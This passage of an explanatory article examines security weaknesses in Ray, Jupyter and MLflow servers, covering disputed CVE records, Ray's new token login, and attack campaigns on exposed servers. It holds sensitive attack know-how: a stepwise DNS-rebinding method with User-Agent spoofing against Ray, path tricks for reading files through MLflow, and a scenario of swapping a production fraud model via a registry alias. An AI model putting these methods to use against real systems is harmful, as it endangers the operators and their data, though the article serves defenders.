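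Ray's guide for Kubernetes gave a command that forwarded the dashboard's port on every interface of the user's machine, with a note not to do so in production. Alibaba Cloud published a similar command in a guide for its customers. The next step in that guide was to open the dashboard in a browser on the same machine, which would also have worked if the command had used only the loopback address.

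Users gave each other similar advice. In a thread on Ray's forum, *Accessing Ray Dashboard from another machine*, someone running Ray in Google's cloud asked how to view the dashboard from a home computer. Those who replied recommended opening it to every network interface. One suggested adding a proxy afterward, and another said some authentication might be needed.

Ray's official advice has since become stricter. By December 2025, its dashboard guide warned against putting the dashboard on the public internet without authentication, and the 2026 version of Ray's guide no longer includes the option to forward the port on every interface. Anyscale's defense is sounder on the listening address than Oligo's claim suggests, because somebody had to change a setting before a stranger could connect, though that person was often following published instructions, including some of Ray's own.

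### What does a "disputed" tag decide?

A "disputed" tag shows that someone has challenged a CVE record, whether or not the challenger is right. According to NVD's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages*, the organization responsible for the record supplies the tag, and the NVD has no control over it.

The CVE Program (2022) set the rules that applied in 2023. The objecting party sent its reasons to the organization that owned the record, which normally had about a week to decide whether the objection was valid. A party that disagreed with the decision could appeal to higher bodies within the program. In one of the policy's examples, which closely resembles Ray's case, a researcher reports a flaw, the maker says the product is working as intended, and the available evidence cannot prove either of them right. The program may then leave the record in place with both views attached.

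The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) carries a "disputed" tag, and its description gives the researchers' claim followed by Anyscale's objection. The tag did not lower the severity score of 9.8, which CISA supplied. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) shows the word "Disputed" under the record's number.

Some other details in the record are misleading. It classifies the missing login as server-side request forgery, which is a different flaw. Bishop Fox had at first swapped the numbers of the two flaws, and the error may have spread from there. The Dark Reading article also has the swap, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Found in Ray AI Framework* has a correction. CISA's assessment, dated March 29, 2024, lists only a proof of concept (a demonstration of an attack), although Oligo Security had reported real attacks three days earlier. That entry was still unchanged after the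 record was revised in December 2025.

CVE records are rarely disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by the CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counts 126 disputed records among the 31,103 with a 2023 number, or about 0.4%. The program had withdrawn only 17 others from that year after a dispute, so a disputed record usually stays disputed. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the board has acknowledged that its policy still does not handle permanently disputed records well.

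The tag mattered to security teams mainly because of how other people's software handled it. Many companies use scanners that compare a list of their installed software with a database of known flaws. Oligo Security said that many of these scanners skip disputed records, but it did not test a set of them or say how many dropped this one. Its one specific example was OSV, which did not contain the record in March 2024.

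The gap has since closed, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the flaw as disputed. GitHub's separate advisory, which OSV also carries, dates from November 28, 2023, but GitHub did not review it until September 30, 2025. The 22-month delay matters because GitHub generally sends automatic warnings to software projects only for advisories it has reviewed.

A scanner of this kind can detect that a company has installed Ray, but not whether outsiders can reach the dashboard, so it would have given the same warning for a well-isolated cluster as for an open one. Until late 2025, there was also no version with a login to recommend. Still, the warning would have prompted some teams to check their firewalls, and teams that had never heard of the Jobs API had few other reasons to do so.

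### A second record, for a login that was off

The dispute started again as soon as Ray had a login, this time because the login was off unless an administrator turned it on. On November 26, 2025, the security company VulnCheck published a new record, CVE-2025-34351, crediting the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives the issue a severity score of 9.3. VulnCheck added that Anyscale planned to turn the login on by default in a future release.

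The record lasted six days. According to NVD, VulnCheck marked it as rejected on December 2 at the request of MITRE, which assigns numbers and supervises the other organizations that do. The stated reason was that, under the vendor's security model, the report "did not identify a valid vulnerability". A later edit added that the record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

The first reason fits poorly with the CVE Program's rules at the time. The rules recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, and directed organizations that could not reach a clear decision to assign a CVE number. They also recommended accepting a maker's statement that its product has a vulnerability, but had no matching rule for a maker's denial. They still left room for judgment, because they partly defined a vulnerability as a condition that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".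 Anyscale's explicit policy is that everyone who can connect is trusted, so a job from a stranger doesn't violate it. But most companies would have an implicit policy that strangers may not run code on their machines, which the same job clearly violates.

The first reason, Anyscale's security model, also applies to the 2023 record, which concerns the same jobs submitted through the same API. If that reason were sufficient, MITRE should have withdrawn the 2023 record too, but MITRE left it published as disputed.

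The overlap between the records is a stronger reason, because the program allows an organization to withdraw a duplicate. On December 17, MITRE revised the text of CVE-2023-48022 to mention that users of version 2.52.0 and later can choose a token login. But the record's list of affected versions still included only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A scanner that relied on that list would have missed version 2.52.0 with its login off, the case VulnCheck had tried to cover.

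The warning remained in some databases after the record was rejected. The NVD leaves rejected records out of its search results by default, but GitHub had made its own advisory from VulnCheck's record. In February 2026, OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) still presented the problem as a critical flaw. Whether a company learned of the problem therefore depended on which database its scanner used.

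The program has accepted other reports of missing authentication in Ray. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package, versions [,2.54.0)* (2026) describes CVE-2026-27482, a vulnerability from February 2026 that affected versions before 2.54.0. Snyk rated its severity as medium.

In August 2026 the CVE Program rewrote its rule on insecure defaults and warned that such decisions can be complicated and disputed. The new rules recommend counting a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, but let organizations exclude one that is consistently well documented and widely known. Both provisions could apply to Ray. Anyone who can reach a Ray server with the login off can run code on it without exploiting another flaw. Anyscale has documented the danger, but Oligo Security's conversations in 2024 suggest that it was not widely known then. The new rules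 don't apply to earlier records, so they don't change the 2025 decision.

### Three disputes under one word

Both sides used "vulnerability" for several different questions. One is whether the code departed from its design. Anyscale is right on this question, because the developers intended the Jobs API to accept jobs from anyone who could connect. The log reader, by contrast, exposed SSH keys, which nobody had designed it to do.

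Whether or not the missing login was a vulnerability, the design suits a laboratory that keeps its cluster on a closed network and has someone to look after the firewall. It suits a team on rented cloud machines much less well, because one changed setting and a missing firewall rule can open the whole cluster to the internet. Many such teams were using Ray by 2023, and a token like Jupyter's would have protected them against simple mistakes. Anyscale decided to build a login and reportedly plans to turn it on by default, which suggests that it came to see some of these problems too, although it still regards the network as the main defense.

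R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* rightly calls cybersecurity a shared responsibility but doesn't say who should do what. Its advice to use password managers and patch promptly does not fit this case, because Ray had no password and Anyscale had released no patch for the flaw.

Only the operator of a running cluster can close its port today. Anyscale sets the defaults for new versions and shares responsibility for deployment instructions with cloud providers and template publishers. The makers of vulnerability databases and scanners decide whether a disputed record reaches the people who need to see it.

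Operators could protect their clusters before the dispute was resolved. Anyscale told users to keep untrusted machines away from Ray, and Bishop Fox told them to put clusters on isolated networks. A security team that took "disputed" to mean no action was needed would have ignored both recommendations.

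## What does Ray's new login protect?

Ray's login is a single token that all of a cluster's users and machines share. Ray rejects requests that don't carry the token. The login protects a cluster only when it is turned on, and Ray left it off by default for most of the feature's first year.

### One secret for every machine

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and usually several worker nodes, which do most of the computing. Clients connect from outside, for example to submit a job from a laptop. The nodes and clients all need the same token. According to Ray's guide to the login, each program looks for the token first in an environment variable, then in a file that a second variable points to, and then in a file in the user's home folder. Ray's developers prefer files because any code that reads environment variables would also see a token stored in one. The file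 holds the token as plain text, so the token's safety depends on who can open the file.

According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, a client sends the token in a header, a labeled line that accompanies a request, and the server compares it with the token the cluster started with. A dashboard user pastes the token in once. Ray then gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests. The cookie lasts for up to 30 days. Scripts on web pages cannot read it, and the browser does not send it with requests that other websites start.

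Ray's new login requires a token on Ray's other ports as well as the dashboard. A password on the dashboard alone would have left those ports open. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), written for Anyscale, lists the dashboard, the service that keeps track of the cluster, and the agents on each machine among the components that check the token. Some connections between programs on the same machine are exempt.

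The login's coverage still depends on Ray's programmers. Most of Ray's internal traffic passes through shared code that includes the check, so new internal services usually get it automatically. But a programmer has to add the check to each new web service by hand. If someone forgot, that service could accept requests without a login, even though the cluster's owner had turned the login on.

### The rollout

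The login arrived in version 2.52.0 in November 2025. It was off unless an administrator turned it on, as VulnCheck pointed out in its since-rejected record. Saglam's announcement had mistakenly called it "an opt-out". In August 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) still described the login as opt-in.

Ray 2.59.0 came out on October 2, 2026, according to pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics. This release turned the login on by default for local clusters. When a Python script starts Ray on its own machine, Ray now automatically creates a token if none exists.

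To start a cluster of several machines, an administrator or a startup script often runs one command to start the head node and others to add the workers. In version 2.59, the head node started this way turns the login on only if it finds a token already on the machine. Otherwise it starts without a login and writes a warning to its log.

A newly rented cloud machine normally has no token, and the log of a cluster that started automatically may go unread. The new default therefore mostly protected developers' own computers, where an earlier script had probably created a token and the dashboard already listened only on the loopback address. It did not protect a new head node exposed to the internet without a token, the kind of server attackers had been taking over since 2023.

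A practical reason for caution was that if a head node generated its own token, workers and clients on other machines would not have it and could not connect. In version 2.59, even a worker with a token on its disk ignores it unless someone also changes a setting, so the worker cannot join a head node that has turned the login on automatically.

According to Ray's development documentation, version 2.61 will turn on the login for every cluster, and a head node without a token will not start. Ray's cluster launcher, a tool that sets up machines in the cloud, will create a token and copy it to each machine. Administrators of other clusters will have to copy the token themselves.

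They will also be able to turn the login off, but only by changing the setting on every node and client. If the settings don't match, the connection fails. This makes it hard to turn the login off by accident, but someone who writes a deployment template can still turn it off for everyone who copies the template, much as earlier templates opened the dashboard to every network interface.

Version 2.61 had apparently not been released by November 16, 2026, when the documentation for the current release still described the 2.59 rules. Until 2.61 is released, an administrator can install the newest version of Ray, start a head node in the usual way and get a cluster without a login.

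Many users don't even have the 2.59 default. In the three months to late October, the eight most downloaded versions ranged from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0 and made up about 53% of downloads, according to pepy.tech. All of them leave the login off by default. Version 2.59.0 had been out for only about three weeks, and the figures include automated software tests, so they are a poor guide to how many running clusters use each version.

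### What can someone with the token do?

The shared token shows only that a request came from someone who has it, so Ray cannot use it to tell two colleagues apart. According to Ray's security guidance, the software has no access controls for developers who share a cluster and no isolation between their jobs. A user with the token can therefore submit a job that interferes with a colleague's work or reads data the colleague left accessible.

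The token doesn't expire, and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs. If an employee leaves or someone publishes the token by mistake, the administrator has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and give everyone the new one. A team in the middle of a long training run has a good reason to put this off.

Ray also sends the token over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy it and use it until the administrator replaces it. Ray's developers recommend encrypting the connection, for example with an SSH tunnel, a private network link or a proxy that uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. They warn against putting a cluster directly on the internet without encryption, even with the login turned on.

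Malware on a cluster could also look for the token. The PCPJack worm collected passwords from configuration files and environment variables, and Ray reads its token from the same kinds of places. On Kubernetes, an administrator can have KubeRay, which manages Ray clusters there, generate a token for each cluster. According to Ray's instructions for this setup, KubeRay then places the token in an environment variable in every Ray container, although Ray's general guide recommends files instead. A malicious job could read the token there and pass it to an outsider. The outsider would still need a way to reach the cluster's ports, so a firewall remains useful.

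### Permission for each user on Kubernetes

Version 2.55.0 gave teams that run Ray on Kubernetes an alternative to the shared token. A package listing, piwheels' *ray*, dates that version to April 15, 2026. According to Ray's guide, each user presents a personal Kubernetes token, and Ray checks with Kubernetes whose token it is and whether that person has the "ray:write" permission for that cluster. If a company has connected Kubernetes to another login system, its staff can use their existing accounts, such as the Google Cloud account in the guide's example.

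An administrator can therefore let an engineer into a test cluster but not the production cluster. Revoking that engineer's access takes one command and doesn't affect anyone else's token. Ray caches approved tokens for up to five minutes, so a user may keep access for that long after losing permission.

This system controls who can enter a cluster but doesn't separate users within the cluster. The guide describes only the write permission, so it offers no way to let a colleague view jobs without also letting them run jobs, a problem Bishop Fox reported in 2023. Ray's containers also hold their own Kubernetes token for traffic between Ray's processes, and a malicious job could probably read it. Like the shared token, users' tokens need to be encrypted when sent over the network.

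### How could a website reach a private Ray server?

CVE-2025-62593, the browser flaw that attackers used in 2026, is a good test of whether a private network can replace a login, because it let a stranger send Ray a job without connecting to that network.

Browsers try to keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. A script from one site generally cannot read replies from another site, or freely choose the headers of requests it sends there. To decide whether two web addresses belong to the same site, the browser compares the protocol, the name and the port. It does not compare the numerical addresses of the machines behind the name. Attackers exploit that omission through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. The technique, DNS rebinding, works against Ray as follows:

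1. A developer who is running Ray opens the attacker's web page, or another page that shows the attacker's advertisement. The browser looks up the attacker's site in DNS, and the attacker's DNS server gives the site's real address, to be remembered only briefly.
2. The browser loads a script from the attacker's server through port 8265, the dashboard's usual port.
3. The attacker changes the DNS entry so that the same name now leads to the loopback address.
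4. The script sends another request to that name and port. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ray on the developer's machine.
5. The name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site. The script submits a job, and Ray runs it.

Ray's test for a User-Agent header beginning with "Mozilla" should have blocked that job. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces a comment in Ray's code that calls the test "very weak" but assumes that a script on a web page cannot change the header.

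That assumption was wrong because the web standard for such requests lets a script set the User-Agent header, and Firefox and Safari follow the standard. The attacker's script could replace the browser's description of itself with another word, and Ray would then treat the browser as an ordinary program. Chrome was safe only because a bug kept it from following the standard.

The script needed DNS rebinding to get around the same-origin policy, and it had to change the header because Ray would otherwise have rejected the job. OSV credits a researcher at Oligo Security with the idea of changing the header, and Jonathan Leitschuh, then at the security firm Socket, with adding DNS rebinding and building a working demonstration. Leitschuh made the attack work on several home networks around Seattle, though it could take a few tries. Some corporate networks block DNS rebinding, but Leitschuh thought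 few do.

To reach a Ray cluster elsewhere on a company's private network, the attacker must know or guess the cluster's internal address and point the name to it. A firewall that blocks connections from the internet doesn't help, because the connection comes from an employee's computer, which may be allowed to use the cluster.

Saglam acknowledges that every machine and service inside the network boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". A browser on one of those machines runs code from whatever sites its user visits, including malicious ones, so a private network cannot fully replace a login. It still makes attacks much harder. An attacker can find an open server with a scan, but an attack through the browser requires someone to visit a malicious page, using a browser that allows the attack and can reach an old version of Ray.

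A token would have stopped the attack at the last step, because the script can't read or guess it. The dashboard's cookie wouldn't help the attacker either. The browser stores cookies by hostname, so a request for the attacker's site would not include a cookie for "localhost", the usual name for one's own machine.

Saglam also advises developers to have Ray listen only on the loopback address, and writes that attackers exploited the flaw by reaching dashboards from elsewhere on an office or home network. This setting protects Ray from other machines on that network, but not from attacks through a browser on the same machine, which Saglam describes earlier in the post.

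### The fix and the 2026 attacks

Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw whether or not the user turned on the new login. Saglam writes that Ray's developers replaced the old test with "proper browser-origin controls". A later release checks for more browser-specific headers, according to release notes in Greptile's *Ray*, so the defense evidently still relies partly on recognizing browsers. Browser makers have also begun to restrict websites' access to local networks, by OSV's count 19 years after they learned of DNS rebinding. They abandoned one earlier attempt, so OSV recommends updating Ray instead of relying on the browser.

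On August 17, 2026, nearly nine months after the fix, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.4, even though the attack works only if the victim opens a web page.

The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA published no details of the attacks and lists the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as "unknown". The notice is good evidence that someone had used the flaw, but it doesn't show how many people they attacked or whether they were after developers' own machines or the clusters behind them.

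The eight most downloaded versions of Ray in the autumn of 2026 all contained the fix. Older copies can remain in places that routine updates miss. Saglam tells users to check projects that specify an exact version of Ray, container base images, machines that run automated tests, and long-running notebook environments.

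## Why are Jupyter servers still hijacked when they ship with a login?

Attackers still hijack Jupyter servers because some operators turn off the login and leave the server reachable from the internet. Jupyter has had a login by default since 2016, so a stranger can usually get in only after somebody has changed the settings. Ray had no login at all until almost nine years later.

### What does an intruder get?

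An intruder can run code in a notebook cell, as the owner would. The code runs in a background program called a kernel, and an intruder who connects to one already in use can read the data its owner has loaded into memory. The intruder can also open a terminal on the server and read, change or delete files. Jupyter's security guide advises administrators to treat permission to run code as roughly equal to all other permissions, because code can do nearly everything the others allow.

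The intruder's code runs with the rights of the account that started the server. A data scientist's account often holds the team's data, SSH keys for other machines and files containing cloud passwords. If the server runs in the cloud, the intruder can also request temporary credentials from the metadata service.

### How people lose the login

Token login has been the default since version 4.3 of the notebook server, according to Jupyter's older guide. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) dates that version to 2016. When the server starts, it generates a random token, 48 characters long in the guide's example, and prints a URL containing it. The user opens the URL, and the browser stores a cookie for later visits. The server normally listens only on the loopback address.

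A stranger scanning the internet can't guess a Jupyter server's default login token. An operator normally has to both remove the login and make the server reachable from other machines before a stranger can get in.

Users can disable the login by setting an empty token and an empty password. Jupyter's guide marks this "NOT RECOMMENDED" unless something else controls access. A company might reasonably do it if staff already log in through a proxy, but then anyone who can reach the server's port directly can use the server without logging in.

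Users wanted to remove the login almost as soon as it appeared. In December 2016 a user asked how to do this on Jupyter's mailing list (Necromuralist, 2016, *How Do You Disable Authentication*). The login token had broken a tool for using notebooks inside the Emacs text editor, and the user had gone back to an older version of Jupyter in the meantime. The server ran on the user's own machine, so the risk was small.

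A 2021 how-to from Code Climate explains how to remove the login completely, after first making sure that the wider internet can't reach the notebook. It says a token adds little because Jupyter's default connection is unencrypted, so anyone who intercepts the traffic can get around the login. That is a fair point about an eavesdropper on the same network, but the token would still keep out a stranger scanning from elsewhere, who can't see the traffic.

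Such advice becomes dangerous when someone copies the setting without the precaution. If the empty token is built into a container image, every server started from that image lacks a login. Such a server usually also has to listen on every interface, as MLflow does in a container.

People open a server to other machines mainly to work remotely or share it. Jupyter's developers originally designed it for one person on one machine, but according to *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), many organizations now run it on company networks, in the cloud or on shared platforms. Jupyter's *Running a notebook server* directs teams to JupyterHub, a separate multi-user system, and warns that running JupyterHub over the public internet raises further security concerns. The same page explains how to protect an ordinary server with a single password. Setting a password turns off the automatic token,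 so a careless user can replace an unguessable token with a weak password.

Attackers can also bypass a login that is still enabled. Jupyter's full startup address contains the login token, so anyone who pastes it into a chat or a public log gives the token away. A malicious notebook file could also exploit a 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-43805, to run a script in the browser of a user who opened it.

Another flaw, which CIRCL's *CVE-2026-40934* (2026) dates to May 2026, let stolen login cookies keep working after a password change. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40934* (2026) explains that Jupyter Server kept signing cookies with the same secret after a user chose a new password. Version 2.18.0 fixed this. An attacker had to steal a cookie first, and in late November EPSS, a system that forecasts attacks on known flaws, put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.3%.

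### What did attackers do with open servers?

Researchers at Aqua Security and Cado Security described five attacks they recorded on Jupyter honeypots. In each case, the attacker got in through an exposed or misconfigured server and didn't need a flaw in Jupyter's code. The attackers had different goals.

*Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) describes a campaign that Cado's researchers found in October 2023. Someone connected from an IP address in Tunisia, opened Jupyter's terminal, checked the processor, tried to gain root access and listed the files. The commands were spread over 195 seconds, which suggested that a person was typing them. The last one downloaded a script that installed the XMRig miner, stopped rival miners and added the attacker's SSH key. The script also installed a rootkit to hide the miner and tried to infect other machines that the server had contacted over SSH.

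The script also searched for cloud credentials and sent them to the attacker through Telegram. Cado had planted fake Amazon credentials that would raise an alarm if used. Soon after taking them, the attacker tried to find out which IAM role they belonged to, then stopped, probably after recognizing the trap. The attempt is good evidence that the attacker wanted to move from the notebook into its owner's cloud account.

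Cado Security's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer*, by Gould (2025), describes a cryptomining campaign reported in March 2025. The attacker first tried a Windows installer, then a Linux script if that failed. Both delivered a miner that supported nine cryptocurrencies. The Linux script installed the miner in two ways, for reasons Cado could not explain. The attacker's server also held a version for machines running PHP, a programming language for websites, so Jupyter was only one of the targets.

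Other attackers wanted network capacity. Aqua Security's *Panamorfi* (2024) describes an intruder who downloaded two Java programs. One let the attacker control the machine through a channel on the chat service Discord. The other, a publicly available tool associated with the game Minecraft, sends connection requests until the target runs out of resources. Aqua showed that its own product could block the attack, but didn't identify any target of a flood.

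The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) referred readers only to Aqua's post, so it doesn't count as a second sighting of the campaign. Its advice to install the latest patches would not have protected a server whose owner had turned off the login.

In November 2024 attackers used open Jupyter servers to pirate sports broadcasts, according to Aqua Security's *Threat Actors Hijack Misconfigured Servers for Live Sports Streaming*. They downloaded ffmpeg, an ordinary video tool, captured streams from the Qatari network beIN Sports and sent them to the video site Ustream. The streams included a Champions League match between Shakhtar Donetsk and Young Boys. Aqua's researchers concluded that the attackers wanted advertising income. In SecurityWeek's *Vulnerable Jupyter Servers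 Targeted for Sports Piracy*, Aqua's Assaf Morag added that relaying the stream through a victim's server helped hide the attackers' identity.

Only one of the five attacks targeted the owner's files. Aqua Security called it the first Python-based ransomware attack on Jupyter. The attacker downloaded encryption tools and a text editor, pasted in a Python script by hand and ran it. The script was meant to encrypt every file in a chosen location and then delete itself. The attack on the honeypot stopped early, so the researchers ran the script in their lab to study the damage.

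Extortion is a likely motive, but it is unproven because the attacker left no ransom note. Aqua's researchers thought that either the attacker was experimenting or the honeypot had shut down before the attack was complete. The attacker had first checked the server by downloading a small text file that the researchers knew from many mining attacks on Jupyter, so a familiar mining group may have been trying a different way to make money.

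### What can a honeypot show?

A honeypot can record an intruder's commands and keep the programs they bring, so it is good evidence of how attackers work. Bait can also reveal what they want, as Cado's fake credentials did. But researchers choose how a honeypot can be entered. If they remove the login, attackers will get in without one, which is little evidence of how often real servers are hijacked that way rather than through stolen tokens or software flaws.

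The published attacks are not a typical sample either. According to a DZone account of the ransomware research, most attacks on the honeypots ended with a cryptominer, but a security company has more reason to write about ransomware or football piracy than about another miner. Researchers can also miss attacks. Aqua's honeypots produce thousands of events a day, and its systems initially did not flag several dozen cases involving ffmpeg because the tool is harmless on its own. The researchers found the piracy only when they later compared programs with network traffic.

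In a broader test, Karl and colleagues set up honeypots for 18 applications, including Jupyter Notebook and its newer interface, JupyterLab. In four weeks they recorded 2,195 attacks, which compromised seven of the applications, some within hours. Because one attacker can strike many times, the total shows how heavily open servers are attacked rather than how many people are attacking them.

There is less evidence about real victims. The security company Permiso found about 50 compromised systems in December 2022, and its *Cloud Cred Harvesting Campaign* reports that most of them ran public Jupyter notebooks. Wiz's summary of the case (2022) lists at least 21 systems, most of them running Jupyter or Kubernetes. Permiso didn't know how the attackers had got in but suspected flaws in web applications. The public notebooks make Jupyter a plausible way in, but some of the attackers may have used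 another.

Aqua's researchers reported in 2024 that attackers were exploiting open Jupyter servers belonging to individuals, startups and larger companies, but they didn't say how many.

To count victims, researchers need to see the traffic between infected machines and the attacker. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs used network traffic data to identify more than 3,400 servers hit by one mining campaign since April 2026. Most of the victims appeared to run other AI software, such as LiteLLM and Ollama, so the figure is not a count of hijacked Jupyter servers. It does show that a campaign can be much larger than a single honeypot would reveal.

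### How does Jupyter compare with Ray?

During the ShadowRay attacks, a network mistake alone could leave a Ray cluster open to attackers, while a Jupyter server is normally open only if its operator has also removed the login. Karl and colleagues found that applications with secure defaults were considerably less likely to be compromised. Their result covers many kinds of software, and people who choose safer products may also be more careful, but it is consistent with Jupyter's default login preventing many break-ins.

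The published target lists for two worms that attacked Ray, TeamPCP's worm (The Hacker News, 2026) and PCPJack (SentinelLABS), do not include Jupyter. Open Jupyter servers may have been too rare to interest the attackers, though the attackers may simply have reused tools they already had for other software.

Anyscale is concerned that adding a login to Ray might break existing programs. Jupyter's developers faced this problem in 2016, when their login token broke at least one tool, but they kept the token as the default. An open Jupyter server today is usually misconfigured, and updating the software does not fix that.

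An update does help when the notebook software itself is at fault, as with Marimo, another Python notebook, in 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-39987 update* describes a flaw that let outsiders run code without logging in, and reports that several groups used it. Mascellino's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (2026) describes a human attacker who broke in through Marimo and reached a bastion host in eight seconds. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) identifies the same flaw.

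A strong token would not have stopped that attack, but a firewall that blocked strangers from the notebook could have. In Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*, Cado's Matt Muir recommends protecting Jupyter with both and setting the firewall to admit only approved addresses.

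## What can an attacker get from an open MLflow server?

A stranger can use an open MLflow server to copy a team's models, change its records and replace the model that its products use. MLflow requires no login by default, so making the server reachable from the internet is enough to let strangers in, whereas a Jupyter operator normally has to remove a login first. Programming errors in MLflow have also let attackers take files from the machine itself, or credentials for its owner's cloud account.

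### What the server holds

If an MLflow tracking server doesn't require a login, anyone who can connect to it can read the settings and results of every training run and learn what the team tried and what worked. They can also change or delete the entries, which may be the team's only record of how it made a model.

An attacker can also download the finished models from the artifact store, where MLflow keeps the files that training runs produce. Closing that storage to outsiders doesn't prevent this, because the open server fetches the files for them using its own permissions.

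Production programs may use the model registry to find which model version to run, so an attacker who can edit the registry can affect machines that aren't reachable from the internet.

CrowdSec, a company that collects reports of attacks, says in *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* that the server also has credentials for the storage, the database and often the machines that train and run models. MLflow doesn't normally show these to its users, so a stranger on an open server can use its access to storage but can't take the credentials and use them elsewhere. The programming errors let attackers take the credentials as well.

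### Replacing a model in production

Suppose an online shop uses a model to spot fraudulent payments, and its payment program loads whichever version has the alias "champion". An attacker finds the shop's open MLflow server and downloads that version. The attacker alters the model so that it approves payments from certain accounts, uploads it as a new version and moves the alias to it. The next time the payment program loads the model, it gets the altered version and approves payments from those accounts, though nobody has broken into the machine that checks them.

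A replacement model can also carry code that runs when a program loads it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists MLflow flaws of this kind, in entries from 2024, for scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow and other types of model. With such a model, the stranger could run commands on the payment machine and request its cloud credentials.

The shop could load a fixed version number instead of an alias, but an attacker might overwrite the files of the version already in use. 0xdf (2026), in *HTB*, did this on SmartHire, a practice machine running a fictional recruitment site that scored resumes with models from MLflow. 0xdf replaced a model's file through MLflow, and the site ran 0xdf's code the next time it scored a resume. The exercise shows that the method works but not that criminals use it, because the machine was designed to be breakable. A team can guard against both kinds of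 replacement by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved model outside MLflow and checking the file against it before loading.

### Reading the server's own files

In 2023 Dan McInerney of Protect AI found a flaw, CVE-2023-1177, that let strangers read files unrelated to MLflow. Constantin explains the flaw in *Protect AI Discovers AI Zero Day in Popular MLOps System*. A user who registers a model version tells MLflow where the model's files are. MLflow didn't check that location properly, so a stranger could name any file the server could read and get its contents.

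An attacker could start by reading `/etc/passwd`, the Linux file that lists users and their home folders. People usually keep SSH keys and Amazon credentials in those folders. Seven in ten of the public MLflow servers that Protect AI examined used Amazon storage, so many of them probably had Amazon credentials on disk.

MLflow had no built-in login at the time. Teams that wanted one had to put a proxy in front of the server, and almost none of the public servers had such a proxy. Version 2.2.1 fixed the flaw, but its release notes didn't list a security fix, so administrators who read them had little reason to upgrade quickly.

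MLflow continued to have similar flaws. Its developers fixed another file-reading flaw in version 2.3.1. GitLab's entries for 2024 include several ways around later checks, such as placing the forbidden path after a "#" or ";" in an address. A 2026 flaw, which affected versions up to 3.9.0, was in the code that registers model versions, as some of the earlier ones had been. MLflow can also store prompts, the written instructions for a language model, and if a request labeled the new entry as a prompt, the server skipped the check on its location.

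### What stayed open when the login was on?

MLflow now has a login that administrators can turn on, but in versions up to 3.9.0 it didn't cover the whole server. The older parts of MLflow's web interface were built with the Flask framework and the newer parts with FastAPI. For the FastAPI parts, the server chose a permission check based on the address in each request, but it had a check only for addresses under the AI gateway, which passes requests to language models. It let requests to any other FastAPI address through without a check.

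GitLab's entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-2652, confirms that it affected servers with the login turned on if they ran under uvicorn, a common program for serving Python web applications. The interfaces for jobs (work the server does in the background) and traces (records of the steps an AI application took) had no protection. A stranger could submit jobs, read their results, cancel running ones and send in false traces. CrowdSec points out that teams use traces to judge whether a model behaves correctly, so false ones could mislead them.

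An attacker who could submit a job could not necessarily run any command. GitLab explains that for CVE-2026-0545, a related flaw in the same job interface, an administrator must first turn on job execution and approve at least one function for jobs to call. The damage then depends on what that function does. CrowdSec therefore overstates the risk when it describes exposed servers as "trivially taken".

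CrowdSec also exaggerates when it calls the flaw worse for an administrator than having no login, because the login still protected the older parts of the server, including the registry. But an administrator who trusted the login might have put a server on the internet that they would otherwise have kept private. Anyscale had raised this concern about false assurance when it explained why Ray had no login.

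MLflow's developers fixed the flaw on February 18, 2026, and released the fix two days later in version 3.10.0. The CVE record came out on May 15. CrowdSec started watching for attacks on June 24 and saw the first on July 20. Over 17 days it logged 352 signals from 129 addresses, averaging about 21 signals a day with a peak of 67.

Each signal records an attempt and doesn't show that a break-in occurred. The public test for the flaw is a single request for the server's list of jobs, so some of the senders may only have been surveying the internet. CrowdSec assigns 79% of the attempts to infrastructure takeover and 5% to data theft, but it doesn't explain how it inferred the senders' aims, and a request for a list of jobs reveals very little about them.

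CrowdSec's data don't show that attackers benefit from the gap between a quiet fix and the public announcement, as it also suggests. The first attack it saw came more than two months after the CVE record. It could have missed attacks before June 24, but it saw none in almost four weeks of monitoring after that.

### How did a webhook test give away cloud credentials?

A webhook is a message that a server automatically sends to a chosen web address when something happens. For example, a team can have MLflow notify another program whenever someone registers a model. MLflow can also test a webhook by immediately sending a sample message and showing the reply. On a server without a login, a stranger can create and test a webhook.

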